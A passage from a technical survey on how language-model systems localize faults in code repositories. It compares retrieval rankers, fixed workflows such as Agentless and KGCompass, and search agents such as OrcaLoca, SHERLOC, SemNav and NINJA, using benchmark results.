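*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested retrieval on other kinds of query. Its 427 samples come from 25 repositories in six languages. In 345 of them, the task is to find files given a pull request, a review comment, the output of a failing test, or an edit that affects other files. The samples with failing tests are the closest to fault localization. Their query is the test command and part of its output, and the gold files are the source files that contain the cause of the failure.

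| Ranker | Recall@20, all 345 samples | Recall@20, 101 failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| RepoMap | 63.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| jina-code-embeddings-0.5b | 48.2% | 26.1% |
| BM25 | 44.5% | 49.3% |

RepoMap ranks files by paths, names and the references between files, without using embeddings, and it did best on failing tests. The output of a failing test mostly mentions the test itself, so embedding models tend to rank test files first, whereas RepoMap can follow a reference from the test to the code. However, the embedding models had no special instructions for the task, and a quarter of the samples come from one project, Gin. When Qin and Xie gave every repository equal weight, RepoMap's overall recall fell to 46.2%, compared with 61.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

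Retrieval also works poorly when many files look alike. Files that implement the same interface have nearly identical outlines, which is why BLAgent needs its second pass. For example, Django has parallel modules for SQLite, MySQL and Oracle, and an issue about "the database" matches all of them about equally well.

A ranker that finds the right file may still miss the relevant lines. The median gold file in *Agent Retrieval Bench* has 515 lines, and typically less than 5% of a gold file is relevant. Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the best file recall on the samples with line labels, but only the fourth-best F1 for lines.

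Finally, a ranker returns a list even when nothing in the repository needs to change. Qin and Xie included 50 issues that maintainers had traced to user error, an external service or another project's code. They tested three rankers with a rule that returned no files when the top score was low, and all three did worse overall than without it. With the rule, BM25, for example, correctly returned nothing for 98% of these issues, but also for 81% of the queries that did have an answer.

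### Retrieval as a first filter

Supporters of retrieval argue that it can be useful without ranking the right file first. BLAgent's plain vector search put the gold file first for 41.7% of the Lite tasks but in the top ten for 87.3%, and a language model can sort ten or fifteen files for a fraction of a cent. Ranking takes little work once the index exists, and updating the index needn't take much either, because most code stays the same from one version to the next. Across the snapshots that Qin and Xie compared, 82% of the chunks were exact duplicates of others.

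They also reply that reading code step by step doesn't reliably overcome a misleading issue. On the Lite tasks with the least word overlap between the issue and the gold functions, Reddy and colleagues' larger retriever had a function Acc@10 of 65.2%, compared with 60.9% for LocAgent. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold never reached a gold file on 27% of the 287 samples tested. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked one in its top 20 on more than half of those. The reverse happened on another 10% of the samples, where the agent found a gold file and the ranker had none in its top 20.

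Reciprocal rank fusion combines rankers with little computation. It scores each file by summing 1 / (60 + rank) across the rankers, so a file that two rankers place fairly high can beat one that only a single ranker places first. Fusing Qwen3-Embedding-8B with RepoMap raised Recall@20 on failing tests to 88.0%, higher than either ranker achieved alone.

It is less certain whether a first filter helps an agent that can search for itself. In a pilot on 45 samples, Qin and Xie gave GPT-5.5 some files to start from and measured the F1 of the files it selected. F1 rose from 0.32 with no starting files to 0.40 with files from the fused ranking. Random wrong files also raised it slightly, to 0.34, and with one run per sample, differences this small may be noise. When given starting files, the agent read slightly less on its own, but more in total once those files are counted.

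Retrieval is most useful when later stages can recover from its mistakes. BLAgent's later stages can choose only from the 15 top-ranked files, which rules out the correct file in about 5% of tasks on Lite, where every fix is in a single file. The loss would probably be larger on the samples in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, where even the best ranker left 30% of the gold files out of its top 20. An agent that uses retrieval as one of its search tools can try again with a new query, as the agent version of *SweRank+* does.

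## Fixed workflows that localize first and repair afterwards

A short list of files can still contain thousands of lines of code. A fixed workflow narrows the files to functions and the functions to lines before a model writes a patch. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) presented the design that most later workflows copied in *AGENTLESS*. They were testing whether the agents of the time needed to choose their own actions. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32%), more than any open-source agent had, at a cost of $0.70 per task.

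### How Agentless narrows the search

The model first receives the issue and the repository's directory tree, without any code, and names the files most likely to need a change. For django-15863, the tree would show `defaultfilters.py` inside the `template` directory, but not the function `floatformat`. This step works poorly when a file's name doesn't indicate what the file does.

Embedding retrieval partly makes up for this because it uses the code itself. The model looks at the tree again and lists folders that seem irrelevant, and Agentless runs the retrieval on the files outside those folders. It then combines both lists of files and keeps the three files that appear most often.

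In the second step, Agentless reduces each of the three files to a skeleton, which keeps the headers of classes and functions but not the code inside the functions. The model reads the skeletons and picks the classes and functions to examine. In django-15863, the skeleton would hide the faulty conversion, but this would do little harm because the issue names the function. Hiding the code matters more when only the body of a function shows that something is wrong. Even so, GPT-4o made worse choices when given the complete files, and doing so cost seven times as much. Xia and colleagues attribute the worse choices to the model's difficulty with long inputs, so newer models may not have the same problem.

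In the third step, the model reads the full code of the chosen classes and functions and selects the locations to edit. The repair prompt contains those locations and ten lines on either side, so it often leaves out the support locations that Fang and colleagues found useful for repair.

The table shows how often the gold location was still present after each step on Lite.

| Step | Tasks with the gold location | Average lines kept | Cost |
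|---|---|---|---|
| Files chosen from the tree | 78.7% | 3,221 | $0.02 |
| Files from embedding retrieval | 70.3% | 3,622 | $0.04 |
| Both combined | 81.7% | 3,424 | $0.06 |
| Classes and functions, from skeletons | 58.3% | 698 | $0.02 |
| Edit locations, one run | 50.7% | 189 | $0.06 |
| Edit locations, four runs merged | 56.3% | 342 | $0.07 |

Localization lost the most tasks, 70 of the 300, when narrowing from files to functions. It cost about $0.15 per task, roughly a fifth of the total. These figures are dated because they come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

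### From locations to one patch

Agentless runs the third step four times with some randomness to produce four sets of edit locations. The model writes ten patches for each set, or 40 per issue. Each patch pairs a piece of existing code with its replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite whole functions.

Agentless then chooses one patch without access to the hidden tests. It runs the repository's existing tests, apart from those the model predicts a correct fix would change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. The model also writes a reproduction test, and Agentless discards patches that fail it. From the remaining patches, Agentless picks the one the model produced most often.

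Voting alone resolved 77 tasks. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction test raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 tasks, so the selection step missed a correct patch in 30 cases.

### Why errors compound

Each stage can choose only from what the previous stage kept. Suppose a workflow chooses files, then functions, then lines, with recalls of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each measured on the gold locations that reach that stage. Of 1,000 gold locations, 900 remain after the first stage, 720 after the second and 504 after the third. The workflow loses about half of the gold locations before repair begins, even though no single stage has especially low recall. If a fix needs two locations and they survive independently, the chance of keeping both is about 25%.

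Running a stage several times and merging the results can recover some of the loss. If the last stage misses at random, two runs would find 91% of the locations that reach it instead of 70%, which would raise the total from 504 to 655. Four runs would raise it to 714. The total can't exceed 720 however many times the last stage runs, because the other 280 locations never reached it. Repeating the whole workflow avoids this limit. Two independent runs would keep about 75% of the gold locations between them, and four would keep about 94%.

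Real runs aren't independent, since the same model tends to misread the same issue in the same way. In Agentless, each of the four runs of the third step kept the gold location in about 49% of tasks. Merging them raised this to 56.3%, out of a possible 58.3%, the share of tasks in which the second step had kept it. Agentless ran its first two steps only once, so more sampling in the third step could not recover the 125 tasks in which the gold location had already been dropped.

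Merging the four sets of locations nearly doubled the amount of code in the repair prompt without leading to more fixes. With 40 patches in each case, Agentless resolved 88 tasks from a single set, 85 from the merged set, and 96 when it kept the four sets separate. With separate sets, Agentless gives the model several short prompts and uses tests to choose among the resulting patches.

### Ranking functions in a knowledge graph

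A workflow with fewer stages has fewer chances to discard the right location. KGCompass, from *Enhancing Repository-Level Software Repair via Repository-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), ranks functions directly, without first narrowing the search to a few files.

It starts by building a graph whose nodes are files, classes, functions, issues and pull requests. Links record which file or class contains a function, which code refers to which, and which code or pull requests an issue's text mentions. KGCompass then scores each function as follows:

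score = 0.6^d × (0.3 × c + 0.7 × t)

- d is the length of the shortest path from the issue to the function. Stronger relationships count as shorter links.
- c is the similarity in meaning between the issue and the function, computed from their embeddings.
- t is their similarity as strings of characters, from 0 to 1. It is higher when fewer single-character edits would turn one text into the other.

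For example, a function at distance 1 with a combined similarity of 0.4 scores 0.24, while one at distance 3 with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.13, so the closer function ranks higher although its text matches less well. The repair model receives the top 15 functions, each with the graph path that connects it to the issue, and up to five functions that a language model suggests from the issue text alone.

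In the Lite task sympy-14814, SymPy fails to print certain matrix expressions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the function `print_MatAdd`, but the correct name is `_print_MatAdd`. KGCompass found the correct function through an issue comment that mentions an earlier pull request. This shows the value of project history, but access to comments may also give KGCompass an advantage, because comments are always written after the report and most systems receive only the report. Yang and colleagues did exclude anything dated after the benchmark's timestamp for each task.

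On Lite, the 20 candidates included 84.3% of the gold files and 58.8% of the gold functions. When a language model chose all 20 by itself, it found 81.0% and 53.9%, so the graph added about five points for functions. Yang and colleagues put more weight on the finding that 69.7% of the gold functions KGCompass found were two or more links away from the issue, which they take as evidence that matching text alone would miss most of them. But a function in a file that the issue mentions is already two links away, so many of these functions may have been easy to find.

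KGCompass resolved 45.7% of the Lite tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $0.20 each, while a later version of Agentless with Claude 3.5 resolved 40.7% at $1.12 each. As is common, KGCompass sometimes found the correct location but wrote an incorrect fix. In django-12589, which concerns an ambiguous column name in an SQL query, it picked the correct method, `set_group_by`, but its patch compared the name with the wrong set of columns.

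### Small agents inside fixed stages

A workflow can also keep its stages in a fixed order but let the model act freely within each one. *Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* (2026) describes such a system, with one agent for localization and another for editing.

The localization agent has seven read-only tools. Four look up files, classes, methods and other symbols, and three follow inheritance and function calls. The agent uses them until it is ready to return a list of locations with a suggested edit for each. In one task from the messaging system RocketMQ, the reported bug was that a counter in the class `StatsItemSet` gave wrong totals when many threads updated it. The agent found the same fault in a second class, `MomentStatsItemSet`, which wasn't mentioned in the issue but also needed the fix.

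The editing agent receives only excerpts from these locations and writes a patch. iSWE checks the patch's format, runs a simple code checker and then compiles the project. It returns any error to the agent for another attempt. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, localization accounted for 31.5 of the 33.3 turns and $1.77 of the $1.86 cost in an average run.

The editing agent can correct some localization errors. On the 128 Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark in seven languages, recall for functions and classes rose from 36% in the first agent's list to 44% in the final patch, because the editor could move to a different place in the same file. File recall fell from 63% to 62%, and it can't rise in this design because the editor never sees files that the first agent missed.

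iSWE resolved 33.6% of these tasks. Another agent, InfCode, resolved 39.1% with GPT-5.2, at $4.78 per task. The comparison is fairer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which three of the systems used. iSWE resolved 32 tasks with that model, compared with 30 and 28 for Java-capable versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands. Differences of two and four tasks mean little, but iSWE cost a third to a half as much.

### How common fixed workflows are

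Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, classified every system submitted to the Lite and Verified leaderboards up to 17 July 2025 into three groups. In the first, the workflow always runs the same stages in the same order. In the second, designers set the stages, but the model has some choice within and between them. In the third, the model decides everything. The table gives the number of entries, with the median and best resolve rates in brackets.

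| Architecture | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, no agents | 23 (27.3%, 46.0%) | 14 (24.7%, 50.8%) |
| Fixed order, one agent | 0 | 4 (53.7%, 68.2%) |
| Fixed order, several agents | 8 (36.7%, 60.3%) | 5 (63.4%, 75.2%) |
| Looser stages, one agent | 16 (38.2%, 60.0%) | 10 (56.0%, 70.8%) |
| Looser stages, several agents | 10 (31.8%, 48.3%) | 15 (40.6%, 74.4%) |
| No set stages, one agent | 10 (24.8%, 56.7%) | 31 (54.2%, 73.2%) |
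| No set stages, several agents | 2 (36.5%, 43.0%) | 4 (54.5%, 62.2%) |
| Unknown | 10 (36.7%, 55.0%) | 16 (43.9%, 66.4%) |

On Lite, 31 of the 79 entries had stages in a fixed order and 12 had no set stages. On Verified, 23 of the 99 entries had a fixed order and 35 had no set stages. Part of this difference reflects a change over time, because few teams still submitted to Lite in 2025.

Workflows without agents had the lowest median score on Verified, but the medians reflect the age of the models as well as the design. This group includes the original BM25 baseline, which ran on models as old as GPT-3.5. Comparing the best entries is somewhat fairer, and the best workflow with a fixed order beat the best entry with no set stages by only two points, or ten tasks. That workflow contained several agents and combined several models, so its lead doesn't show that the fixed order helped.

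### Where they stand in 2026

Plain Agentless now trails agents on the same model. Of the five scaffolds *CONTEXTBENCH* ran with GPT-5, it resolved the fewest tasks and found the smallest share of the gold files. The version with agents inside the stages has done better, with iSWE at or near the top of two Java leaderboards in March 2026. All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier.

Researchers also still use fixed workflows for experiments. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Agentless, KGCompass and ExpeRepair to represent repair systems that retrieve a limited amount of code before writing a patch. The paper calls this approach a mainstream practical route, although its definition also covers some agents. Each system passes its locations to repair at a known point, so the researchers could insert the gold locations there and leave the later stages unchanged.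 Even with these locations, all three systems resolved fewer than half of the Lite tasks.

This kind of measurement is one of the main arguments for fixed workflows, because developers can see which stage lost the gold location, replace that stage and rerun only what follows. An agent may take 30 or 40 turns, and Xia and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell which turn went wrong. Replacing a stage can also show that it wasn't the main problem. When one team replaced Agentless's localization stage with a search agent called OrcaLoca, its Lite entry resolved 123 tasks, one more than the Agentless entry, though the two may have differed in other settings.

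Fixed workflows are easier to reproduce because every run follows the same steps, though the patches can still vary because most of these systems sample several at random. The workflows' costs are also more predictable than those of agents, and usually lower. With GPT-4o, Agentless used 78,000 tokens per SWE-bench Lite task, while SWE-agent used 498,000 and resolved fewer tasks. But agents can also be inexpensive. Moatless, which lets an agent search with a limited set of tools, cost $0.14 per task with the same model and resolved 24.7%.

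The main objection to a fixed workflow is that it can't return to the search when repair shows that the location was wrong. If Agentless picks the wrong function, it writes 40 patches around that function. When all of them fail the reproduction test, it ignores the test and submits one of them. iSWE stops once its patch compiles, without checking whether the issue is resolved. Some workflows do have a loop, but it may not go back to the search. PatchPilot, for example, sends partly correct patches back to the stage that writes patches.

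Searching again after a failed test would help only if the system could tell a wrong location from a bad test. Agentless wrote a test that appeared to reproduce the fault for 213 of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, but the developers' fix passed only 94 of those tests. A system that searched again after every failed test would therefore often abandon the right location. More reliable tests would make searching again more useful, as would better evidence about which code a failing test runs. CodeR and PatchPilot both use this kind of evidence.

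A fixed search is also at a disadvantage when the issue contains few clues to the bug's location. Xia and colleagues found that Agentless did about as well as the leading commercial systems when the issue named the location or contained a stack trace or useful keywords. When the issue contained none of these, the commercial agents did better, and Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agents' more complex search tools.

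## Agents that search the repository step by step

An agent chooses each search after seeing the result of the previous one. If a promising function turns out to be irrelevant, the agent can go back to the directory listing or try another word from the issue. Agentless can't do this once it has picked its three files. But the agent may look in the wrong places, or stop too early or too late. Agent designs differ mainly in what a tool call returns and in how much of the search the software controls instead of the model.

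### The search loop

A typical search goes like this:

1. The model reads the issue and forms a hypothesis about which code could produce the symptom.
2. It makes a tool call to test the hypothesis, such as a search for a name from the issue.
3. It reads the result, which may be a list of matches or a piece of code.
4. It keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis and chooses the next call.
5. It stops when it has enough evidence, or when it reaches a limit, and names the locations.

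Chen and colleagues write most of these steps into LocAgent's instructions. The model extracts keywords from the issue and looks each one up in the code. It then finds the function where the problem starts and follows the calls from there until it can explain the failure. Finally, it lists and ranks the functions that may need to change.

In the simplest systems, the agent's hypothesis about the fault's location exists only as text in the conversation, alongside everything the agent has read. Agents can also have trouble ending their search. SHERLOC allows at most 20 turns and then tells the model to answer from what it has found. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed that final instruction in a test on 100 tasks, F1 fell by 5.0 points, so some runs evidently don't finish without it.

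Agents spend much of an ordinary repair run searching. Tamoyan and colleagues studied five models in SWE-agent and OpenHands and found that the agents spent an average of 18.5 turns and over 320,000 tokens locating the fault before their first patch. Those turns were 48% of the total, which they describe as half the agents' budget, and exclude any searching after the first patch.

### Shell commands and text search

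The most general tool is a command line. Searching for "floatformat" with `grep` returns every line that contains the word, with its file name and line number. This works on code in any programming language and needs no index, but the results include tests and every other mention of the name. A search for a common word can return thousands of lines, and printing a long file puts all of it into the model's input.

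SWE-agent, released in 2024, replaced parts of the raw shell with commands made for language models. Its developers had found that models often struggled to compose and debug ordinary shell commands. In its original version, opening a file shows a window of about 100 lines, and a search with too many matches returns a request for a narrower query. OpenHands keeps the shell and adds a file viewer. SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands and relies on the shell, on the assumption that newer models can handle it.

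### Searching by class and method name

AutoCodeRover, also from 2024, searches the syntax tree, a representation of the code as nested classes, functions and statements. Its `search_class` call returns a class's definition, or only the name and method signatures if the class is large, and its `search_method` call returns a method's code. The agent therefore gets a complete unit of code from one call instead of a list of lines that mention a name.

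Such a search still needs a name to start from, and overlapping tools can waste calls. *OrcaLoca* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django. An agent that doesn't know where the class `ModelChoiceField` is defined calls `search_class`, which returns the class and its file path. Because it now has the path, the agent calls `search_class_in_file` and receives the same class again.

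### Following imports, calls and inheritance

The code that must change may share no names with the issue. Chen and colleagues give the example of a security hole in a user profile page, where the fix may belong in a validation function used throughout the program. An agent can find that function by following function calls from the profile page, but with text search each step takes at least one tool call.

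LocAgent builds a graph of the repository in advance, which usually takes a few seconds. The nodes are directories, files, classes and functions. The links show which node contains, imports, calls or inherits from which. The agent has three tools:

- `SearchEntity` takes keywords and returns matching nodes with their code, either folded, as a preview or in full.
- `TraverseGraph` takes a starting node, a direction, a number of steps and the types of link to follow. It returns everything within reach, laid out as a tree.
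- `RetrieveEntity` returns the complete code of a chosen node, with its file and line numbers.

One use of `TraverseGraph` can therefore list all the functions within two function calls of a suspect function, even if they are in distant directories. RepoGraph, an add-on for other agents, offers a similar search that returns the relevant lines of code and their immediate neighbours in the graph. Chen and colleagues object that this supplies context without helping the agent move through the repository, because RepoGraph has no nodes for files or directories.

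*CoSIL* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) searches a repository without building a graph of the whole repository. The model first picks suspicious files using the issue and the directory tree, then reconsiders them after seeing which files they import. Within the chosen files, it picks a class or function to read, and a separate model call (the pruner) judges whether that code is relevant to the issue. CoSIL adds relevant code to the context and makes its neighbours in the call graph available for the next step. It discards irrelevant code without making that code's neighbours available.

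With the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CoSIL ranked a correct function first on 43% of Lite tasks and 44.6% of Verified tasks. Jiang and colleagues removed its components one at a time and found that the step-by-step search mattered most. If the pruner wrongly rejects a function, the agent also misses the functions it would have reached through that one, unless it reaches them by another route.

A graph's accuracy also depends on the program that extracts it. The syntax of a call such as `obj.run()` doesn't by itself show which of several `run` methods the call reaches. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Execution for Efficient Code Localization* (2026) adds that graph methods need separate preparation for each programming language. LocAgent, for example, handles only Python.

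### Managing the search: OrcaLoca

In the systems above, the model decides what to do next, and Yu and colleagues argue that this makes searches unstable and repetitive. In OrcaLoca, the model can propose several actions at each step, but the software queues them and always runs the one with the highest priority.

OrcaLoca sets an action's priority to the number of times the model has proposed it, and raises the priority of actions closely related to code that the agent has just read. Before running an action, OrcaLoca checks which piece of code the action would return and skips the action if the agent has already seen that code. This prevents the repeated `ModelChoiceField` search.

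The full code of a large class or file would take up too much of the context, and an outline might leave out the faulty code. OrcaLoca therefore has a second model score each method in the class for relevance to the issue, then adds the highest-scoring methods to the queue as separate actions with a higher priority, usually 2.

OrcaLoca also removes old search results from the model's input. At every step, the model lists the locations it currently suspects, and the software scores each earlier result by its average distance from them in the graph:

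distance = sum over suspected locations of the shortest path to that location / number of suspected locations

If the model suspects two functions, a result one link from the first and three from the second has a distance of 2, while a result five links from both has a distance of 5. OrcaLoca keeps only a fixed number of the closest results. This works well when the model's suspicions are roughly right, but it may discard the evidence needed to correct them when they are wrong.

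Yu and colleagues report that OrcaLoca found the right function for 65.3% of Lite tasks, against an average of 53.5% for the systems on the Lite leaderboard.

### A traced search: django-14580

Yu and colleagues illustrate OrcaLoca with the task django-14580. Django can generate migrations, Python files that describe changes to a database. Here it generated one that crashed because it used `models.Model` without importing `models`. The issue emphasizes `CreateModel` and `MigrationWriter`, but the fault is in neither.

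The table shows the code involved in the search and what an agent can conclude from each piece.

| Code | What it does | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| `MigrationWriter` | Assembles the file and writes every import that the other parts request | The import was missing before the file was assembled |
| `OperationWriter` | Turns one operation into text and passes on the imports for its arguments | It drops no imports, so none arrived |
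| `CreateModel` | Stores the model's name, fields and base classes | It doesn't convert the base classes to text |
| `serializer_factory` | Chooses the code that converts each kind of value to text | Only the converter for classes handles `models.Model` |
| `serializer.py` | Contains the converters | The converter for classes writes `models.Model` with an empty list of imports |

The developers' fix adds the import to that empty list. The fault was easy to miss because an ordinary database field in the same migration adds the same import. The reporter's model had only a custom field, so the import was missing.

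At the seventh step, the queue included an action to open `models.py`, which contains `CreateModel` and looks promising based on the issue. But the model had already proposed searching for `serializer_factory` three times, so OrcaLoca ran that search first. It then moved `serializer.py` up the queue because the file is closely connected to `serializer_factory`. Before the final answer, it removed `CreateModel` and `OperationWriter` from the context. Yu and colleagues chose this case as a demonstration, so it shows how the queue is meant to work but not how often it helps.

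### SHERLOC: four tools and a short search

The designs of 2026 respond to the same problems in different ways. SHERLOC has no queue or prebuilt graph. Its four tools return:

- a file or a range of its lines, with suggestions if the path is slightly wrong
- the matches for an exact string anywhere in the repository, with the surrounding code
- the directory tree, without folders such as documentation
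- the files that a given file imports and the files that import it.

Tamoyan and colleagues focus more on helping the agent recover from problems. Their software warns the model when it repeats unproductive calls, shortens old results when the context fills up, and repairs malformed but unambiguous tool calls.

SHERLOC outputs a list of line ranges, each with a diagnosis. In the task django-12858, Django wrongly rejects a valid way of sorting records. SHERLOC identified two lines in `django/db/models/base.py`. Its diagnosis was that the function `_check_ordering` failed to recognize one kind of expression, and it included a suggested change to the condition. The issue gives the error code but doesn't name that function.

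With the open model Qwen3-235B, SHERLOC ranked a correct file first on 84.33% of Lite tasks, taking five turns on average. *SweRank* reports a score about one point lower, calculated without 26 of the tasks, so the difference means little. On Verified, SHERLOC's recall@1 of 81.27% was 13.2 points above the best earlier result that Tamoyan and colleagues cite.

When repair agents were given findings from the ordinary version of SHERLOC, their resolve rate rose by an average of 4.39 points across five models in two scaffolds. They also used 36.7% fewer tokens on localization. The SHERLOC paper reports a larger average gain of 5.95 points, but this figure takes the better of two versions in each of the ten settings. The second version used only findings that GPT-5.2 had rated highly after seeing the gold patch, which would not be available in practice.

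### SemNav: resolved links and a record of candidates

*SemNav* (Wei, Lei and Li, 2026) starts with a conventional text search, which gives the agent a broad list of candidates. The agent then checks and reorders the list. Unlike a reranker such as BLAgent's, it can also add files that the text search missed.

SemNav resolves calls like `obj.run()` with a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a name to its definition. When the agent requests the functions that a given function calls, SemNav looks up the calls that couldn't be resolved from syntax alone and returns the functions they refer to. Some calls remain unresolved because what a name refers to in Python may not be determined until the program runs.

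The agent can read a function as a short summary, as source code or as a "Semantic Card". To make a card, a separate model call reads the function and its links, then describes what the function does and how it might relate to the issue, with a few lines of code as evidence. Cards reduced the material in the main agent's context by 48.2% compared with reading the full source. That figure leaves out the tokens the separate call uses to read the source and write the card.

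SemNav keeps a record, outside the conversation, of each candidate and the evidence for it. Before the agent submits its answer, it can call a tool that compares the leading candidates. The tool either confirms the list or returns a question for the agent to investigate.

With the small model Gemma 4B, SemNav reached 82.7% Hit@10 for files on Lite, against 68.3% for the best of the other systems. With Qwen3.5-35B, its lead shrank to less than a point (90.0% against 89.3%). But its lead in ranking a correct function first was 9.0 points with Gemma and 10.7 with Qwen. A stronger model can apparently find the right file with almost any tools, but still benefits from help in choosing among functions.

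### NINJA: separate contexts for separate files

Fang and colleagues address the crowded context by dividing the search among several agents. In NINJA, a navigator searches for promising files but doesn't read their functions in detail. It sends each file to an inspector, which starts with only the issue and the file's name. The inspector reads functions, follows calls into other files where necessary, and returns the suspicious functions with an explanation. The navigator keeps lists of suspicious functions, explored files and files still to inspect, and decides whether to send out another round of inspectors.

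With Qwen3-Coder-30B and no special training, NINJA had a file-level Acc@5 of 79.3% on Lite and a function-level Acc@5 of 71.1%. Fang and colleagues then removed parts of the design:

| Version | File Acc@5 | Function Acc@5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NINJA | 79.3% | 71.1% | 51,700 |
| One round of inspection only | 69.9% | 65.6% | 41,700 |
| No list of explored files | 77.3% | 69.9% | 58,700 |
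| Navigator and inspectors merged into one context | 43.5% | 41.5% | 24,600 |

The merged version used less than half as many tokens, but this doesn't explain its poor result, because full NINJA still reached 74.2% at the file level when limited to 25,000 tokens. However, the drop to 43.5% probably overstates how much a single context hurts results. With the same model, OrcaLoca reached 64.0% with one main agent, and CoSIL reached 79.2% using 24,300 tokens. A design made for several agents may work badly when one agent has to do everything.

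### Linear and parallel exploration

Most agents explore linearly, running one search or opening one file per turn. If a fix spans several parts of a program, a linear agent may use its whole budget in the part where it started. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to give each part of the repository its own specialist agent, which a coordinating agent can consult.

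The evaluation used 105 issues from three Python projects: Ansible, Open Library and qutebrowser. In 83 of the issues, the fix changed at least two source files. The F1 scores in the table are calculated over the pooled files from all the issues. Every row except the last uses Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Configuration | F1 | All gold files found (of 83 multi-file issues) | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
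| Issue text only | 0.199 | 5.5 | 1,000 |
| Python session for exploring the repository | 0.598 | 26.0 | 320,000 |
| The same in a better scaffold | 0.677 | 24.7 | 650,000 |
| Search and file-reading tools added | 0.695 | 31.7 | 850,000 |
| Map of the repository's parts added | 0.684 | 29.0 | 850,000 |
| Specialist agents added | 0.664 | 30.3 | 1,120,000 |
| LocAgent | 0.540 | 29.0 | 1,370,000 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.751 | 29.0 | 110,000 |

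Most of the gain came from letting the model explore over many turns. The map and the specialists together lowered F1 by 0.031, but Fattha and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the scores issue by issue. The coordinator consulted a specialist on only about half the issues. When it was instructed to consult one on every issue, F1 rose by 0.012, which could easily be chance.

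These results replace those of an earlier version of the study, which used only Ansible issues and found that specialists gave small models the highest F1 by a large margin. The revised version has more projects and stricter controls, including checks that agents couldn't read the fix in the repository's later history. However, it tests parallel agents with only one model, and an AI agent that could see the fixes wrote 38 of the issue texts. LocAgent considers only Python files, which make up 82% of the gold files, but even on those files alone its F1 was 0.582, well below the 0.719 of the coordinator with tools and no specialists.

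Fattha and colleagues also gave the coordinator Agentless's predictions as a list of files to start from, but F1 changed by only 0.006. An agent that can search for itself seems to gain little from a weaker localizer's suggestions.

A single agent can also make several tool calls in parallel in one turn. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Execution for Efficient Code Localization* proposes this mainly to save time, since agents that make calls one at a time take longer to explore a repository thoroughly.

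### How searches go wrong

An agent may accept the first plausible file and stop or, in the extreme case, not search at all. When Tamoyan and colleagues ran SHERLOC with DeepSeek-R1, the model answered without any tool calls on 10% of the Verified tasks. Recall on those tasks was 69.3%, compared with 73.6% on the rest. The gap may be small because the model skipped the search mostly on easy issues or already knew the projects. NINJA's file-level score fell by 9.4 points when it had only one round of inspection, which is stronger evidence that stopping early does harm.

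The opposite failure is a search that repeats itself. The model requests code it has already read, under a slightly different name. OrcaLoca blocks the repeated call, SHERLOC warns the model, and CoSIL limits the number of steps. A limit prevents an endless run but doesn't make the earlier steps more useful. In Fattha and colleagues' tests, the agent with only a Python session hit its step limit in 51 of 315 runs, compared with 30 when it also had search and file-reading tools.

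Irrelevant code causes trouble more gradually, by filling up the context. Each remedy can lose useful information. OrcaLoca's pruning can remove evidence, a Semantic Card can misdescribe a function, and a NINJA inspector works without the findings of the other inspectors in its batch.

Agents also find one correct file and miss the others. In Fattha and colleagues' study, the best configuration found every gold file for an average of only 31.7 of the 83 multi-file issues over three runs. Codex had the highest F1 but did no better on this measure, so a stronger model didn't solve the problem.

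Some of the files the agents miss are documentation, which no call or import connects to the code. On the older Ansible issues, Codex found 73% of the gold code files but only 23% of the documentation files, most of them guides that the issues don't mention. On qutebrowser it found 91% of the documentation files, but nearly all of those were the same reference page, which the project generates from a settings file, so it changes whenever that file does. Agents also have difficulty with files that don't exist yet. The fixes created ten new source files, and the best systems predicted the correct path for three of them.

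### Whether special tools still help

The argument against special tools is that a capable model can do the same work with a shell. Fattha and colleagues' most controlled comparison supports this. Adding search and file-reading tools to the Python session raised F1 by 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.039. The model made about 17 file reads and 14 searches per issue with these tools, and wrote equivalent Python code when it didn't have them. The five-scaffold comparison in *CONTEXTBENCH* is consistent with this result, since the shell-based mini-SWE-agent had the best file-level F1 with GPT-5.

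Special tools can cause failures if the model doesn't use them correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 often sent LocAgent badly formed requests, such as a list written as a string, and LocAgent stopped on many issues until Fattha and colleagues added a step to repair the requests. This may partly explain why LocAgent does poorly in some other researchers' tests. In Fang and colleagues' runs with Haiku, its function-level Acc@5 on Lite was 37.2%, compared with 52.0% for OrcaLoca and 68.3% for CoSIL. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, OrcaLoca scored highest at 39.0%, followed by LocAgent at 25.4% and CoSIL at 24.6%, so a ranking of tool designs from one model may not hold for another.

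Most of the evidence for special tools comes from results like those of Wei and colleagues, who ran each system with three open models on Lite. The table shows how often the top-ranked file and function were correct.

| Model | Level | mini-SWE-agent | LocAgent | CoSIL | SemNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | File | 49.0% | 54.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 4B | Function | 25.3% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 34.3% |
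| Qwen3.5-9B | File | 29.3% | 59.3% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Function | 25.3% | 24.3% | 42.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | File | 68.0% | 73.7% | 70.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Function | 53.0% | 27.7% | 39.0% | 63.7% |

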